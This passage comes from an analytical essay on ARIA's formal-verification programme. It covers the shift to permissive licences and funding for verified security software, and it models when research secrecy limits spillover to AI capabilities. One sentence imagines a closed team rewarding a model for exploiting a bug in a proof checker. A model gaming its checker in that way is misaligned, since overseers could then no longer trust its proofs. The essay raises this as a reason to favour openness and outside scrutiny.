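Nora Ammann took over the programme in spring 2026 (ARIA, *Term-limited by design*, 2026). That May, she revised Dalrymple's thesis, moving the £18 million to the programme's tools for writing and checking proofs. This work is now open-source or permissively licensed by default, so companies can use and change the code, and sell products based on it, with few restrictions. Ammann wants others to reuse the tools, look for faults in them and keep developing them after the programme ends in 2027.

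The thesis also changed the tools' purpose. The original plan was to build international agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers. Ammann now considers timely agreement less likely and aims instead to make society more resilient, for example by proving that important software has no flaws for an AI attacker to exploit. In the model's terms, ARIA seems to have lowered its estimate of p, the chance that developers of powerful systems adopt the safer approach. More of the safety gain would then have to come from hospitals, network operators and others who protect themselves with verified software. They need access to the tools, which is a reason for openness regardless of what AI laboratories do.

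However, ARIA cancelled the award because the capabilities would soon exist anyway, and that reason does not justify giving away the tools. ARIA says its programmes pursue things that are unlikely to happen without its intervention. If that is true of the toolkit, the programme is far ahead of everyone else, and developers of general AI would not otherwise have had most of the help it gives them. The case for openness then depends on that help being small or the benefit from wide use being large.

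The help may go beyond the training tasks that Dalrymple hoped laboratories would use. Ammann's design includes a database in which many AI agents work at the same time on their own copies of a project, merge their results, and keep a record of dead ends. If it handles proofs well, a company might adapt it for agents that write ordinary code. The effect is probably modest, because companies are working on this problem too. Still, a funder could ask for this part of the toolkit to be judged separately from the proof checker.

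The rules for applied projects also became looser. In May 2026, soon after Dalrymple handed over the programme, ARIA offered £20 million for security-critical software with proofs that a computer can check. This time it welcomed start-ups, established companies and universities. One suggested project is a verified server for SSH, the protocol engineers use to log in to remote machines. ARIA planned to give three to six teams about £2.5 million to £3.5 million each, and to pay a separate team to attack every system in eight-week cycles.

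The teams own the software and any tools they build along the way, but must publish all specifications and proofs. If a team has taken no steps to put its system into use within 12 months of finishing, ARIA may reassign the commercial rights or require an open release. ARIA had asked for a secure facility about a year earlier, but was now more worried that results would go unused.

ARIA has since backed eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million, slightly more than it first offered. They range from containing AI agents to protecting the code on millions of Android devices. Dalrymple's former programme reopened to applicants on 4 September 2026 and will review new proposals in quarterly batches.

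### How much secrecy can save

MIRI and ARIA could both have been right, because the value of secrecy depends on the lead time. A funder who withholds a result prevents spillover only until someone else finds the same thing. Secrecy can therefore save at most q × g × L (uptake × speed-up × lead time), which is all the time that publication would have lost.

Secrecy also reduces the safety gained, because developers cannot adopt a method they have never seen. Suppose keeping a result closed until others find it halves p, from 2% to 1%. With r at 10 percentage points, the safety gain shrinks by 0.1 points, which is equivalent to losing 12 days at the earlier rate. If a one-year delay followed by full release lowers p by only a tenth, the loss is equivalent to about 2.4 days. The table applies both policies to the three results from the first illustration of the model, where half of developers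 take up each result.

| Result | Time lost if published at once | Net effect of staying closed | Net effect of a one-year delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% speed-up, 365-day lead | 1.8 days | 10.3 days worse | 0.6 days worse |
| 10% speed-up, 30-day lead | 1.5 days | 10.7 days worse | 0.9 days worse |
| 10% speed-up, 500-day lead | 25 days | 12.8 days better | 15.8 days better |

The table uses guesses for how far secrecy would reduce adoption, and it assumes that nothing leaks. But the pattern does not depend much on the exact figures. Secrecy is worth the lost adoption only for a result that would speed up general AI a great deal and that nobody else is close to finding. A funder who applied the strict criterion would have refused to fund most such results.

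MIRI thought it might find a deep idea that few other people were looking for. ARIA concluded that frontier companies would soon have much of what it planned to restrict. Each organisation's policy suits the situation it believed it was in, though neither could be sure of its lead. If there is an even chance each year that another group finds a result, the result has a one in eight chance of staying secret for three years.

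Soares recognised that the longer MIRI delayed a decision, the more it would know about where an idea might lead, but the less time other safety researchers would have to build on it. Another group might also find the same idea in the meantime, which would waste one group's work.

### Choosing among the measures

Secrecy is one of several ways to limit spillover, and some of the others continue to work after a competitor finds the same result.

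| Measure | Route it blocks | Cost in scrutiny and adoption | After independent rediscovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing projects with little use in general AI | The programme's own contribution to search methods, library learning and new designs | None for the chosen work, but other safety research may go undone | Still works |
| Closed work | Copying of methods, code and training tasks | High on both counts | Little left to protect |
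| Delayed or selective release | Early use, or use by developers outside a chosen group | Moderate, and higher if the delay is long | Little left to protect |
| Restrictive licences | Copying of code, or of a method under patent | Low for scrutiny if the code is public, but higher for adoption | Copyright fails, but a patent may hold |
| Funding applications instead of general methods | Direct payment for better search or learning | Low, and adoption may rise | Still works |

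When funders limit spillover by choosing which projects to support, nobody has to guard the results afterwards. If a better way to audit specifications leaks through a departing employee or a badly protected server, it will not become a faster search algorithm. But funders must choose before they know what the research will find. MIRI's work looked harmless by any practical standard, yet Soares thought it could lead to advances in capabilities. Project choice is more reliable for checkers and audit tools, whose uses are easier to foresee, than for theories of learning.

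In theory, closed work blocks the most routes, including the use of specifications as training tasks. It does not prevent an accident inside the project, and it depends on the discretion of the people who leave. When MIRI changed direction in 2020, some of the researchers who had done the closed work took jobs elsewhere, and they took what they had learned with them. Secrecy is also especially harmful to research on proofs. Lean users could raise doubts about DeepSeek's proofs because DeepSeek had published them. A closed team with the same problem might have gone on rewarding its model for exploiting a bug. A few outside reviewers who agree to keep the results confidential would reduce that risk, though they would find fewer mistakes than a whole community of users.

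Selective release was part of MIRI's plan. Soares wanted the option of sharing a finding with the public, with other closed safety groups, or only with groups that took security seriously and were committed to the common good. Selective release is a good way to get criticism, but it works less well for adoption, because the companies whose use of a safer method would reduce risk most are the ones that build the most powerful general AI. Giving them the method raises p and q together. A funder may do better to choose which parts of a result to release than to choose who sees it. For example, users of a verified firewall need the specification and the proof to check what they are getting. The funder could hold back the records of failed attempts and the data that trained the prover, which users do not need.

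Licences do little to limit spillover, because copyright protects the text of a program but not the method behind it. A company can read a description of a search algorithm and write its own version, much as CodeEvolve's developers did within months of AlphaEvolve's technical report. With today's coding agents, this might take days. A patent can cover a method even when somebody else invents it independently, but the applicant has to describe the invention in public, and British and European law does not allow patents on mathematical methods or computer programs as such. Even a valid patent would be hard to enforce against a company that used the method only inside its own data centres. ARIA's 2025 call let applicants choose between patents and trade secrets. Its 2026 default of permissive licences gives up this control altogether, and ARIA cannot take back the rights to copies it has already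 released.

For a programme that wants people to use its results, the most promising measure is to fund applications rather than general methods. ARIA's cybersecurity call excludes "pure tooling projects", and a verified SSH server doesn't help an AI company train its models better. Two teams can independently verify the same server without making anyone less safe. But a team working on an application can easily end up developing a general method. ARIA requires its teams to make AI central to their work and expects their targets to become more ambitious about every eight weeks. The easiest way for a team to keep up may be to build a much better proof-search tool, which it would own and could sell to an AI laboratory.

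The duty to publish specifications and proofs also gives laboratories training tasks, and hard tasks based on real systems are scarce. It took about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of the seL4 microkernel, the core of an operating system. But ARIA's teams will produce few tasks compared with what laboratories already have. Eight projects that each finished a target every eight weeks would complete around 50 targets by November 2027, while Google DeepMind trained AlphaProof on 80 million statements. Laboratories could split each proof into many smaller tasks, but the total would still be small. Keeping the specifications and proofs secret would do much more harm than good, because customers cannot trust a verified system without knowing what its makers have proved.

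The teams' general tools deserve more attention than their proofs. A funder could let a team keep its verified product but require the team to publish the specification and proof immediately. The funder could also ask for a review before the team sells or releases any search method that works outside its own project. This would keep the most useful part of ARIA's 2025 conditions without requiring a secure facility or excluding companies.
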